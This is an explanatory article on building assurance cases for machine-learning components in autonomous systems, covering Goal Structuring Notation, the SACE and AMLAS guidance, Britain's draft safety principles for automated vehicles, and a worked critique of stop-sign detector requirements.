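# Assurance cases for machine learning in autonomous systems

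## What an assurance case is, and why learned components are hard to fit into one

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated context. When the property is acceptable safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades. Developers of driverless cars, autonomous aircraft and robots now write them for systems with learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data or experience. Engineers developed the method for machines whose designers could explain each part. Most of the difficulty with learned components arises because nobody can explain a neural network in that way.

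Two sets of guidance from the University of York define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system in a given application and environment. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), covers a single learned component, and *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), covers the whole system around it. Under this definition, a sound safety case for a delivery robot in a fenced warehouse does not show that the robot is safe on a pavement.

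### Where the practice came from, and who reads a case

In Britain, safety cases have been used longest in nuclear power. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, every plant needs a licence before it operates, and a standard condition of the licence is an adequate safety case (Wilkinson 2002, *Safety Cases*). The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases later, after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people on 6 July 1988. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first being that operators should submit a safety case for each installation to the regulator (Thompson and Taylor 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Regulations followed in 1992. Rail transport and military systems also require safety cases, according to *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*.

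These industries already had safety rules, which according to Kelly's *Introduction to Safety Cases* (2011) were often prescriptive codes. Wilkinson's example is a 1965 British rule that once a power press's tools had been set, nobody could use it until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device. An inspector can enforce such a rule without judging whether the press is safe. In a safety case regime, whoever creates the risk has to identify the hazards, choose the controls and explain why they are sufficient. An independent regulator challenges the explanation and can prohibit the activity.

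The regulator's staff are the first readers of an assurance case, and Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, issues guidance to its inspectors on how to judge the cases they receive. Independent assessors, certification authorities and the developer's own engineers read them too. Wilkinson thinks the people who prepare the case gain most. He describes an offshore operator who, while preparing one, noticed long runs of pressure-relief pipe without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on the repair. These are a regulator's anecdotes, not measurements of the effect. He also concedes that some operators submit poor cases for well-run installations, and others submit flattering cases for poor ones. The judge Haddon-Cave (2017) listed an outsourced, paper-heavy safety case among the failings behind the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft.

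### Goal Structuring Notation

Long arguments in prose are hard to check, so many authors draw them. The commonest drawing method in this field is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s. The Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) contains a worked example about a press in a factory. Shortened, with an assumption, a justification and an assurance claim point added in the manner of the standard's other examples, it comes out like this:

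- Goal G1: The press is acceptably safe to operate in the plant.
  - Context C1: the press design, the way staff operate the press, and the plant.
  - Strategy S1: argue over every operating hazard on the list.
    - Context C2: the list of identified operating hazards.
    - Assumption A1: The list contains all credible hazards.
    - Justification J1: The safety standard for this kind of machine permits a hazard-by-hazard argument.
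    - Goal G2: The design sufficiently reduces the danger that the plunger traps an operator's hands. (No support yet.)
    - Goal G3: The design sufficiently reduces the danger that the drive machinery traps an operator's hands.
      - Goal G4: A safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts.
        - Solution Sn1: the inspection report. (Assurance claim point ACP1 sits on this link.)
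      - Goal G5: The press stops safely if anyone tampers with the cage. (No support yet.)
  - Strategy S2: argue compliance with each applicable standard and regulation. (No support yet.)

A goal is a claim, and it must be a full sentence that could be true or false. A strategy explains the step from a goal to the goals beneath it. It adds no claim of its own and can be left out where the step is obvious. A context defines terms and sets the scope of the claim, and it applies to everything below the point where it is attached. An assumption is a statement deliberately left without support, and it also applies to everything below. A justification gives the reason for choosing a particular goal or strategy, and applies only to that goal or strategy. A solution, despite its name, is a pointer to an item of evidence.

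An assurance claim point marks a link or an item that the author must give a separate argument for trusting. At ACP1, that argument would cover who inspected the press, whether they inspected this particular press, and whether anyone has altered the cage since. The author could also replace assumption A1, that the hazard list is complete, with an assurance claim point on the list and argue for its completeness with evidence. Hawkins and colleagues do this in SACE, because a forgotten hazard is much more likely for a car in city traffic than for a press bolted to a floor.

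Once several presses have such arguments, an engineer can turn their common structure into an argument pattern, a template with blanks to fill in. For example, a pattern might start with the claim "{System} is acceptably safe to operate in {site}", followed by one goal for each {hazard}. Patterns save work and spread good practice, but Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, warn that reuse in the wrong setting can be dangerous, so a pattern should come with a description of where it applies.

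The notation can also show challenges to an argument. A critic can attach counter-evidence or a counter-claim to any element or link, and if the challenge succeeds, the element is marked with a cross. Engineers call this kind of reason for doubt a defeater. The Working Group acknowledges that a diagram establishes nothing by itself and only shows the reasoning so that readers can dispute it.

### Hazards, acceptable risk and operating conditions

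A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in its environment. Exposed drive belts within reach of an operator are a hazard, and so is a car approaching a crossing without slowing because it has not detected the person on it. A safety requirement states what the system, or one part of it, must do to control the risk from a hazard. In the AMLAS guidance, for example, an object detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, from 50 metres away.

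A risk acceptance criterion states how much risk is tolerable. British regulators ask for risks "as low as is reasonably practicable", a test that weighs the cost of a precaution against the risk it removes. Hawkins and colleagues name three usual sources for a criterion: the performance of an existing system, existing standards, and the views of experts, users and other stakeholders. The choice is contentious for autonomous systems because people may tolerate less risk from a machine than from a human doing the same job. The Working Group thinks an author may leave "safe" undefined in the top goal and define it through the supporting argument. The SACE pattern instead attaches a definition of "sufficiently safe" to the top goal and includes a separate argument that the definition is acceptable. This seems the better practice for a driverless car, because otherwise a reader could accept the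 whole argument but reject the standard of safety it uses.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which designers intend the system to operate, such as road types, speeds and weather. SACE uses an "operational domain model" for this purpose. In GSN, the ODD is a context, so every claim beneath it applies only under those conditions.

### Supervised learning

Most learned components in today's safety cases come from supervised learning. Engineers collect a training set of n examples, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), in which each xᵢ is an input, say a camera image, and each yᵢ is a label, say "30 mph sign", usually assigned by a person. They suppose that some unknown function f links inputs to correct labels, and they look for a function h that approximates f. To find it they choose a loss function ℓ, which measures how far a prediction is from its label, and adjust the parameters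 of h to make the average loss on the examples small:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A low training loss proves little, since a lookup table of the training set would score perfectly and be useless on the road. h should also generalise, meaning it should be right on inputs outside the training set. A safety argument therefore needs a claim about the loss over all the inputs the component will receive in its ODD. Engineers cannot compute this loss, but they can estimate it or, in limited regions, bound it.

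In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues count both the trained model and the hardware and software that run it as part of the learned component.

### What breaks

A conventional speed limiter, for example, must cut engine power above 90 km/h. A designer assigns this requirement to a control unit, a programmer writes a comparison between measured speed and 90, and a tester tries 89, 90 and 91. A reviewer can trace any line of code to the requirement it serves, and any requirement to the code and tests that address it. SACE assumes this discipline in its baseline process. Requirements at each level of the design preserve the intent of those above and trace back to them, and verification at each level supplies evidence that the components meet them. In a goal structure, the trace provides the strategy for dividing "The limiter meets its requirement" into smaller goals about design, code and tests,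 until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to support.

If a network that reads speed signs replaces the limiter, the training program and the code that runs the network in the car are still ordinary software, and both can be traced to requirements in the usual way. But the network's behaviour comes from millions of numerical weights set by optimisation. No group of weights was written to meet the requirement about 30 mph signs, so a reviewer cannot check that requirement against a particular part of the file. The goal "the network reads signs correctly" also does not divide naturally into smaller goals about parts of the network. An author therefore tends to support it directly with test results, relying on one large inference where the limiter's argument had a dozen small ones. A serious case needs an assurance claim point at that inference, backed by a long argument.

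Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the loss more broadly. They argue that classical cases depend on precise specifications and predictable behaviour, and that AI systems disrupt both. They write mainly about generative models, and part of their argument does not apply to a sign reader with frozen weights and ordinary deterministic arithmetic, which gives the same output for the same image every time and does not change its behaviour with the wording of a prompt. Their argument still applies in that an engineer cannot reason from the network's inner workings to its output. An engineer who has read the limiter's comparison and knows it is right at 91 and at 200 km/h can conclude that it is right at 150, but a network that reads two photographs of a sign correctly may still misread a third taken between them.

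The trace is missing because of how the component is specified. Paterson and colleagues write that machine learning replaces detailed software specifications with representative data sets. Engineers accept this because for many tasks nobody can write a detailed specification. For example, no one has stated which arrangements of pixels make a pedestrian. But if the data encode what the component should do, a gap in the data is a gap in the specification, and a wrong label is a wrong requirement. The training program flags neither as an error. Engineers can still write requirements on the output, for instance that the box drawn around a pedestrian fit within some margin. But checking such a requirement takes a label that shows where the pedestrian really was, so the check also depends on the data.

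Learned components also differ in the kind of errors they make. A fault in the limiter is a mistake that someone can find and remove, so the requirement can properly include the word "always". Developers of a sign reader expect some errors however well they work. If it misreads one sign in a thousand and the car passes 200 signs a day, it will misread one every five days on average, and there may be no faulty line of code to correct. The claim therefore has to be about rates. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that traditional cases already use probabilistic models of risk. The new difficulty is that an error rate doesn't show how often errors cause harm. Reading 60 as 30 makes a car drive too slowly, while reading 30 as 60 may send it past a school at twice the limit. An ordinary accuracy score counts the two errors equally. Paterson and colleagues accordingly separate claims about performance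 from claims about safety, which depend on the system, its environment and the hazards present.

Finally, a learned component's inputs are harder to cover in testing. The limiter receives one number, so a tester can divide its range into "below" and "above" and try both sides of the boundary. One high-definition colour frame contains more than six million numbers, and the camera operates in an open world where, as Paterson and colleagues observe, nobody can list all the possible inputs. An ODD can restrict the car to dry motorways in daylight, but it cannot list everything the camera might see there, such as a sign on the back of a lorry, a sign half covered by a sticker, or a sign meant only for vehicles leaving at the next exit.

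Without a trace, the author of a safety case has to assemble support from several kinds of evidence:

- training and test data, to show that the examples represent the ODD and carry correct labels;
- test results and operating records, to estimate how often the component fails;
- formal verification, to prove a precisely stated property for every input in a stated set;
- simulation and synthetic data, to try situations that are too rare or too dangerous to stage on the road;
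- explanations of a model, to suggest which features of an input led to its output;
- redundant models and runtime monitors, to limit the harm when the component is wrong.

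## From the whole system to requirements on the model

A test result or a proof supports a safety case only when it is relevant to a stated requirement, and engineers have to derive that requirement from the harm the whole machine could do. SACE, the York method for whole autonomous systems, sets out how to do this in eight stages that lead from a description of the operating environment to requirements on the parts of the system. Each stage ends with a GSN argument pattern. Paterson and colleagues take the derivation further for one component, a camera-based detector of stop signs, and arrive at a score that a test program can compute, although the step to that score is the weakest in the derivation.

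### What SACE covers

Hawkins and colleagues issued SACE in July 2022 and version 1.1 on 27 July 2026. According to its change history, the new version renames and redescribes the documents of Stage 8, on verification, revises that stage's argument pattern, and makes a few minor changes elsewhere. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) adapts SACE to trains that exist only as concepts, so that a developer can judge feasibility before spending heavily.

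The pattern starts from the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, and divides it into a claim about operation inside the defined operating context and a claim about operation outside it. To support the first claim, the argument is that the hazardous scenarios have been found, that a specification of safe behaviour covers each one, and that every level of the design preserves the specification.

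Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" exists, though they call the term extremely challenging to define. They also limit the SACE guidance to work before deployment, although the top claim covers the system's whole life. A safety case built only from the SACE activities therefore still needs an argument about monitoring, maintenance and updates in service.

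### The eight stages

In Stage 1, engineers define the operating context. They state which capabilities are autonomous, write the operational domain model, and describe operating scenarios, such as a robot and an office worker approaching the same corner from opposite directions. These documents and the reports that validate them support the claim that the operating context "completely and correctly" defines the scope of safe operation. The domain model for an office robot should record what the walls are made of, because lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may not detect a translucent wall. Too much detail, however, produces more combinations than anyone can analyse. Hawkins and colleagues concede that nobody can list every scenario for an urban street, so the evidence cannot fully support the claim of completeness. They recommend comparing the list with field data, which at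 least shows how often unlisted situations occur.

Stage 2 produces a list of hazardous scenarios, an analysis of the system's decisions and a validation report. They support the claim that engineers have identified all the hazardous scenarios. At each point where the system must choose, the analysts combine the real state of the world, the system's belief about it and the available options. Some of the combinations for a robot following a planned path look like this:

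| Object in the path | Robot believes an object is there | Robot's choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Change path | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction |
| Yes | No | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| No | No | Continue at the same speed | Safe |

A system's false belief that an object is present can also be dangerous. For example, a car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there may cause a rear-end collision. Hawkins and colleagues define a hazardous scenario by what the system is doing, the state of the environment and the system's decision, and they treat the belief as a possible cause. The hazardous scenario is therefore the same whether a robot drives on because it missed an object or despite detecting it, and engineers can identify the scenario before they know which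 parts of the robot will be learned.

The main product of Stage 3 is the safe operating concept, a specification of sufficiently safe behaviour for the whole system. It contains the definition of "sufficiently safe", a set of system-level safety requirements and, where necessary, reduced operating domains, which are tighter limits for particular conditions. For example, a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors may continue to a safe place at low speed. The requirements cover only behaviour visible from outside, such as a car keeping enough distance to react if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. Requirements on the braking system come later. For each hazardous scenario, the assurance case includes an argument that meeting the concept sufficiently mitigates that scenario.

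Stage 4 turns the concept into safety requirements for each tier of the design, from the vehicle through subsystems such as sensing and control to components such as perception. The claim at each tier is that its requirements capture the intent of those one tier up. The evidence is a justification report. A bare link between two requirements in a database is not enough, because the report must explain why the lower requirements suffice. For requirements on components that use machine learning, Hawkins and colleagues continue the work with AMLAS.

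Stage 5 produces a design for each tier, a log of the main design decisions and their justification, and a review by someone independent of the designers. These support the claim that each tier's design allows the system to meet that tier's requirements. The designers must consider robustness to unexpected conditions, tolerance of known faults, and runtime monitoring. For a high-risk system, the reviewer may have to come from another organisation.

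A system can meet all its requirements and still do something dangerous that they don't cover. Stage 6 therefore examines the chosen design for hazardous failures. A safety analysis report and a set of mitigations support the claim that engineers manage those failures acceptably. For the office robot, analysis may show that the object detector can miss translucent walls. The designers could add a different type of sensor, but they would then have to repeat the analysis because the change may introduce new failures. New requirements from this stage go back into Stage 4, so the three stages repeat together at every tier.

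Stage 7 covers operation outside the intended context, which can begin without warning, as in a flash flood. The author must show that the system detects the boundary of its domain, remains safe while crossing it, and has a minimum risk strategy once outside, such as returning to the domain or handing control to a person. The stage's outputs include a description of how the system interprets the boundary, an assessment of the transitions in and out of autonomous operation, and evidence that the strategy works. Sensors often cannot measure the boundary directly. A car whose domain excludes intense rain might instead use the rapid setting of its automatic wipers, which is acceptable if the wipers reach that setting before the rain reaches the limit. Handing control to a person takes time, and Hawkins and colleagues cite around 35 seconds for a human driver to stabilise a car's steering.

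Waymo's recent problems with its robotaxis show why the boundaries of a car's operating domain matter. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that California's motor vehicle regulator barred the cars from motorways after several incidents, including one on 5 November 2026 in which three of them drove into a construction zone. In June, Waymo had recalled 3,900 cars over a software issue that could lead them into closed motorway construction zones. If closed zones are outside the cars' domain, the cars failed to recognise its boundary, but if they are inside it, the error was in the scenarios or the design.

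Stage 8 produces a verification strategy, plan, log and results to support the claim that the system demonstrably satisfies each safety requirement at each tier. The assurance case author chooses testing, formal verification or both, and justifies the choice. For testing, the author argues that the system passed, that the test cases cover the requirements, the domain, the scenarios and rare dangerous situations, and that the test platform resembles the real one. For formal verification, the author argues that the proved property captures the requirement's intent and that the mathematical model resembles the system. Hawkins and colleagues advise using proofs only alongside tests, because the mathematical model's simplifications are hard to justify for a complex environment.

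### Choosing the risk criterion

"Sufficiently safe" is defined at Stage 3, and every later number depends on that definition. A developer might require the machine to do better than people on average. For cars, Hawkins and colleagues mention the alternative of judging performance scenario by scenario. A car that protects its passengers very well but endangers cyclists could meet the average requirement, while a criterion for each scenario should expose the danger. They also point out that the engineers who judge a car's risk acceptable are usually not the people who bear it, so the developer should document and communicate the basis of that judgement.

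Britain is now setting a criterion of this kind for self-driving vehicles. Its Law Commissions, which advise the government on reforming the law, asked the public to choose among three: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver. No option won a majority, but the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 then set a minimum. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads are safer with them than without them. The draft statement came out on 17 June 2026 with the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that ran until 9 September.

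The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act allows. This is already above the average driver's standard, since the average includes distracted, impaired and drunk drivers. Critics consider it unambitious for machines that do not get tired, and some fear that the public will be slower to accept the vehicles. Industry respondents replied that nobody has defined a higher standard or shown how to measure one. The Department for Transport adds that a higher standard could go beyond a draft United Nations regulation, which also refers to competent and careful drivers, and so delay vehicles that would save lives. When the previous government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against.

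The draft's ten principles describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, keeping control of the vehicle and responding to hazards in good time, and they set no numerical targets. The trade association techUK supports that choice in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, but without targets, whoever writes a safety case has no figure for how many missed stop signs are tolerable. The Department for Transport reasons that if each vehicle behaves as a careful and competent driver would, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. That inference needs its own argument, because an examiner can watch a car handle every junction correctly for an afternoon and learn almost nothing about an error that occurs once in a thousand junctions.

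According to the National Law Review, one principle is that comparisons with human drivers should use data from comparable places and circumstances, and from British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. To set a number, a developer would therefore have to measure how often such drivers miss a stop sign, which crash statistics do not show. The Department cites research by Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States, but it treats this as a comparison with the average driver and warns that the result may not hold for other operators or for British roads.

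In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, the lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne object that asking a vehicle to "be considerate around" pedestrians and cyclists sounds weaker than the standard the principle is meant to express. They also regret that the draft principles do not expressly address cyber resilience, data collection or monitoring. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) records that the government saw no need for separate principles on cyber resilience or explainability. The Department considers other parts of the regulatory framework better suited to many such matters.

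The criterion was still unsettled in October 2026. techUK reported that month that the Department would analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect. It also reported that the remaining consultation on the wider framework should come around the turn of the year. A developer writing a British safety case can use "careful and competent" as a working criterion, since the phrase is in the Act, but has to supply and defend the numbers.

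### From a hazard to a requirement on a component

As an invented example, suppose a developer decides that a car is allowed to miss one stop sign in 1,000 miles, and the car's routes have 200 stop signs in that distance. The car is then allowed to miss 1 sign in 200, or 0.5%. To work out what this limit requires of the camera and its detector, engineers need to know how the parts of the car can combine to cause a miss.

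A fault tree begins with the unwanted event, here "the car fails to stop at a stop sign", and works back to its causes. Some causes, such as brake failure or a planning program that fails to act on a registered sign, are sufficient alone, and their probabilities roughly add up. If the engineers reserve 0.1% for these, 0.4% remains for signs that the car never registers. Other causes matter only together. If the car also carries a map of stop signs, it fails to register a sign only when the camera misses it and the map lacks it. If the map lacks 10% of signs, the camera could miss 4%, because 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004. This multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. A temporary sign at roadworks is absent from the map, and it may also be hard for the camera to detect because it is dirty or badly placed. If the camera's misses all fall on unmapped signs, it may miss only 0.4%.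 The requirement on the camera's detector can therefore change tenfold depending on what the engineers assume about the map.

A fault tree helps only with failures that somebody has thought of. HAZOP, the hazard and operability study, helps people think of more by having them apply a list of guidewords to each part of a design. For perception, Hawkins and colleagues suggest interpreting "less" as detecting fewer objects than are present, and "other than" as giving an object the wrong class, such as mistaking a stop sign for a give-way sign. They also propose two additional guidewords for autonomous systems, "intermittent" and "erroneous but credible". A picture of a stop sign on an advertising board could cause the second kind of error. Once engineers have chosen the camera and detector, they can switch to failure modes and effects analysis, which starts from the known ways each part fails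 and traces the consequences upward through the system.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from control actions instead of parts. For each action, analysts ask how it could be unsafe to omit it, perform it when it isn't needed, perform it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. For braking at a stop sign, the answers include a missed sign, a phantom sign, a sign detected too close to the junction, and a detection that flickers so that the car releases its brakes. A late detection can happen with every component working as designed, so a fault tree that lists only broken parts would leave it out.

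### The stop-sign example

Paterson and colleagues begin their worked example with a similar budget. Engineers decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver, and divide by the number of signs the car will pass in that distance to get an acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The detector sees each sign in a series of video frames, and the car uses the result from each frame to update its estimated probability that a sign is there. From the frame rate and the way the decision component uses the results, engineers can work out in how many frames the detector must find each sign.

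They also need a distance, which depends on the car's top speed and its worst braking in bad conditions. The example uses 80 metres. That is the stopping distance of a car travelling at 16 m/s (about 36 mph) that takes one second to react, covering 16 metres, and then brakes gently at 2 m/s², covering another 64. At 60 mph the same calculation gives about 207 metres, so 80 metres suits a fairly slow road or much harder braking.

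The result is three safety requirements on the detector:

- SR1: It must correctly detect any stop sign on the car's planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: The probability that it reports a stop sign on the planned route where none exists must be below 1% in each frame.
- SR3: It must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

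SR2 exists because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind or provoke other drivers into overtaking suddenly. SR3 exists because a sign in the wrong place may appear to apply to the wrong road.

The next step is to restate these requirements in terms that suit a learned model. Object detectors draw a box around each object they find and attach a class and a confidence score. Testers compare each box with one that a person has drawn by calculating the intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box counts as correct if this ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the proportion of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the proportion of real signs it finds. As testers lower the confidence score at which they accept a box, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the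 area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these areas over all object classes.

Paterson and colleagues then set two machine learning requirements. MLR1 is that mAP for stop signs must be at least 0.90. MLR2 is that the detector must meet MLR1 across these conditions: rain and fog, each from none to high; no sun glare, or glare at angles of 0, 30 or 60; normal, bright or dark ambient light; signs that are unobscured, 10% obscured or 50% obscured; and no damage, minor damage or severe damage to the sign. These figures only illustrate the form such requirements take, and a developer should not copy them into a real safety case.

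### Where the numbers come apart

SR1 applies to each frame, while the budget limits the number of signs missed. A car approaching a sign at a steady 16 metres per second, with a camera taking 10 frames a second, is within 80 metres of it for five seconds, or 50 frames. If the detector had an independent 5% chance of missing the sign in each frame, the probability of missing it in all 50 would be 0.05⁵⁰, about 10⁻⁶⁵. If a miss in one frame always meant a miss in every frame, the probability would be 5%. The real value is likely to be far closer to 5%, because successive frames show the same sign with the same dirt on it in the same light. A detector that finds 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and always misses the twentieth has a 95% per-frame detection rate. With 200 signs in 1,000 miles, it would miss ten, while the invented budget allowed one.

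Because signs stay in view for different lengths of time, the detector can miss a larger proportion of signs than of frames. Suppose a test drive passes 100 signs, half of them at speed, with 40 frames each, and half in queuing traffic, with 360 frames each. At a required rate of 95%, the detector may miss 1,000 of the 20,000 frames. It could therefore miss 25 of the signs passed at speed in all 40 of their frames, a quarter of all the signs, and still meet the requirement.

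SR1 can also mean that the detector must find each sign in 95% of the frames in which that sign appears. No sign would then go entirely undetected, but no finite test can establish that the detector meets this requirement for every sign the car will ever meet. The requirement also doesn't limit when the misses occur. A sign in view for 20 seconds could go undetected for the first second, which was all the time allowed for reacting in the 80-metre calculation.

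SR2 has a similar problem with false detections. At 10 frames a second, a rate of 1% per frame means a phantom stop sign about every 10 seconds, or 360 an hour. A car that braked for all of them would be unusable, so the decision component has to combine frames. Suppose it accepts a sign only after three detections in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, the probability of three false detections starting at a given frame would be 0.01³, or one in a million, which is about one phantom sign in 28 hours. But an advertising board mistaken for a stop sign stays in view as the car approaches, so the error can persist across frames. If each false detection lasts two seconds, the same 360 false frames make up 18 phantom signs an hour, and all of them pass the three-frame rule. The rule also makes a real sign easier to miss when the detector sees it only intermittently. Meeting SR1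 and SR2 is therefore little evidence of safety until the designers have fixed the rule and measured how errors cluster in time.

Translating the requirements into mAP loses more information. Paterson and colleagues describe mAP as a weighted combination of the three requirements, but a score of 0.90 doesn't ensure that any one of them is met. A detector that finds 90% of the signs with no false boxes, and never finds the rest, has an average precision of 0.90 but falls short of the 95% required by SR1.

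A detector can pass MLR1 with a false detection rate ten times the limit in SR2. For example, suppose a test set has 1,000 frames with one sign each and 1,000 empty frames, and a detector finds every sign but also reports a sign in 100 of the empty frames. Its false rate on empty frames is 10%. If the false boxes are spread evenly through its confidence scores, its precision is about 1,000/1,100 at every threshold, so it scores 0.91 and passes MLR1. With 9,000 more empty frames in the test set, the same detector would report 900 more false boxes, and its score would fall to about 0.50. The score depends on the mix of frames in the test set, and the share of empty frames is far higher on a real road than in most test sets.

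The mismatch is worse for position, because intersection over union compares boxes in an image, while SR3 limits error in metres on the road. A stop sign 0.75 metres wide and 80 metres away is 9.4 pixels wide in the image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If the detector draws the box one pixel too wide and one pixel too high, the overlap is still about 0.82, which counts as correct under the usual threshold. But a car that estimates distance from the size of the box would place the sign about 72 metres away, an error of nearly 8 metres when SR3 allows 1.2. A lidar could supply the distance instead, making the box less important, but SR3 would then no longer be a requirement on the camera's detector alone.

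Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that the step needs justifying. They ask developers to show, from distances calculated on the development data, that an overlap too poor for the mAP requirement also violates the distance requirement. The safety argument needs the converse, that the position error stays within 1.2 metres whenever the detector meets the mAP requirement, and the one-pixel example contradicts this. Elsewhere in the paper they warn that a single value can rarely serve as a safety threshold, so developers need several metrics and must trade them off. The stop-sign example would be stronger if it followed this advice.

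MLR2 is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify whether the detector must reach 0.90 in every combination of the listed conditions or only on average. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. If the detector must reach 0.90 in each, a developer needs enough photographs to estimate a score for every one, including half-hidden, badly damaged signs in high fog and darkness. If it must reach 0.90 only on average, it can fail in fog and still pass because it does well in clear daylight. The list also omits distance from the sign, although the car has to start reacting at 80 metres, where a sign is much harder to detect than at 10 metres.

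A developer could fix most of this by stating the requirements at the output of the decision component, where frames have already been combined and the confidence threshold is fixed. One requirement would limit the proportion of signs that the car fails to confirm by the time it reaches braking distance. Another would limit phantom signs per hour of driving, and a third would limit the position error at the moment the car confirms a sign. Each would apply separately in each of the conditions that matter most. These rates take far more driving to verify than a frame score, because each approach to a sign counts once, however many frames it contains. mAP would remain useful for comparing candidate models during development.

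Paterson and colleagues name two common ways to validate machine learning requirements: expert review, and simulation of a system that obeys the requirements. The simulation's designer has to decide how the permitted errors occur. If the simulator drops 5% of frames at random, the car will stop at almost every sign and the requirements will look sound. If it hides 5% of the signs in every frame, the car will drive through one junction in twenty without stopping, even though the detector meets SR1.

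## AMLAS: building the argument for one learned component

AMLAS starts from the safety requirements of the whole system. Engineers allocate the relevant ones to a learned component, then build a safety case for that component. In the 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues divide the work into six stages with 17 activities and 34 documents, lettered A to HH. Engineers finish each stage by filling in a GSN pattern, so the argument develops alongside the component.

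| Stage | Activities before the pattern | Main documents produced |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Allocate system safety requirements to the component | Allocated requirements (E) |
| 2. Requirements | Translate them into machine learning (ML) safety requirements; validate the translation | ML safety requirements (H); validation results (J) |
| 3. Data | Define data requirements; generate the data; validate the data | Data requirements (L) and their justification (M); three data sets (N, O, P); generation log (Q); validation results (S) |
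| 4. Learning | Create the model; test it | Development log (U); model (V); internal test results (X) |
| 5. Verification | Verify the model independently | Verification results (Z); verification log (AA) |
| 6. Deployment | Integrate the model into the system; test the integration | Log of erroneous behaviour (DD); integration test results (FF) |

Engineers may go through the stages several times. If verification shows that a pedestrian detector fails in low sun, they may have to collect more images or change the requirements.

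### From scoping to deployment

In Stage 1, the guidance's requirement for an object detector is to identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away, with no ML technique or metric specified. This requirement depends on the rest of the car, just as the limit on the camera's missed stop signs depended on the car's map. The top claim of the component's safety case, also made at this stage, is that the component satisfies its allocated requirements in the defined environment. The safety case for the whole car relies on this claim, which the pattern supports with one argument about development and another about deployment.

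Stage 2 translates the requirement into one that a test program can check. In the guidance's example, every box the detector draws must be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A detector that never drew a box would satisfy this, so the developers need further requirements, such as identifying any person present with an accuracy of at least 0.93. AMLAS calls for requirements on both performance and robustness. The claim that the model satisfies the allocated requirements then rests on two smaller claims, that the translation is valid and that the model satisfies the translated requirements. Expert reviews or simulations provide evidence for the first claim, which was hard to support in the stop-sign example.

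In Stage 3 the developers specify the data they need and explain why such data would let them train an adequate model. They then check that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The data come in three separate sets. The developers use development data to train and tune the model and internal test data to compare candidates, while a separate team uses verification data to try to make the model fail. Developers must not see the verification data, since they could train a model to pass on those particular images without fixing the weakness they expose. The claim for this stage is that all three sets are sufficient for their purpose.

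Stage 4 produces many candidate models. The developers choose the one that best balances requirements that may conflict, such as few missed pedestrians and few false alarms, and record the reasons for their decisions in the development log. They support the claim that the model's development was sufficient with the chosen model's score on the internal test data and with arguments that its type, its parameters and the development process were appropriate. The log is the main evidence for those arguments, but it is fairly weak evidence because it records the developers' reasons without showing that those reasons were good.

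The claims from Stages 3 and 4 support the claim that the model meets its requirements only indirectly, so Hawkins and colleagues attach them to it at assurance claim points. A careful process and good data make a test result more believable, but they cannot replace it, because a model trained on excellent data can still miss pedestrians.

Direct support comes from Stage 5, where engineers who did not develop the model verify each requirement by testing, formal verification or both. The argument repeats this pattern for every performance and robustness requirement, each time with a claim that the verifiers were sufficiently independent. For a critical component, this may mean that they work in another organisation.

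In Stage 6, the developers install the model as a component and test the system in operational scenarios, such as negotiating a roundabout. They also predict the model's errors and argue that the system will detect them and respond safely. For example, if the model briefly stops detecting a pedestrian, the car can assume the person is still there.

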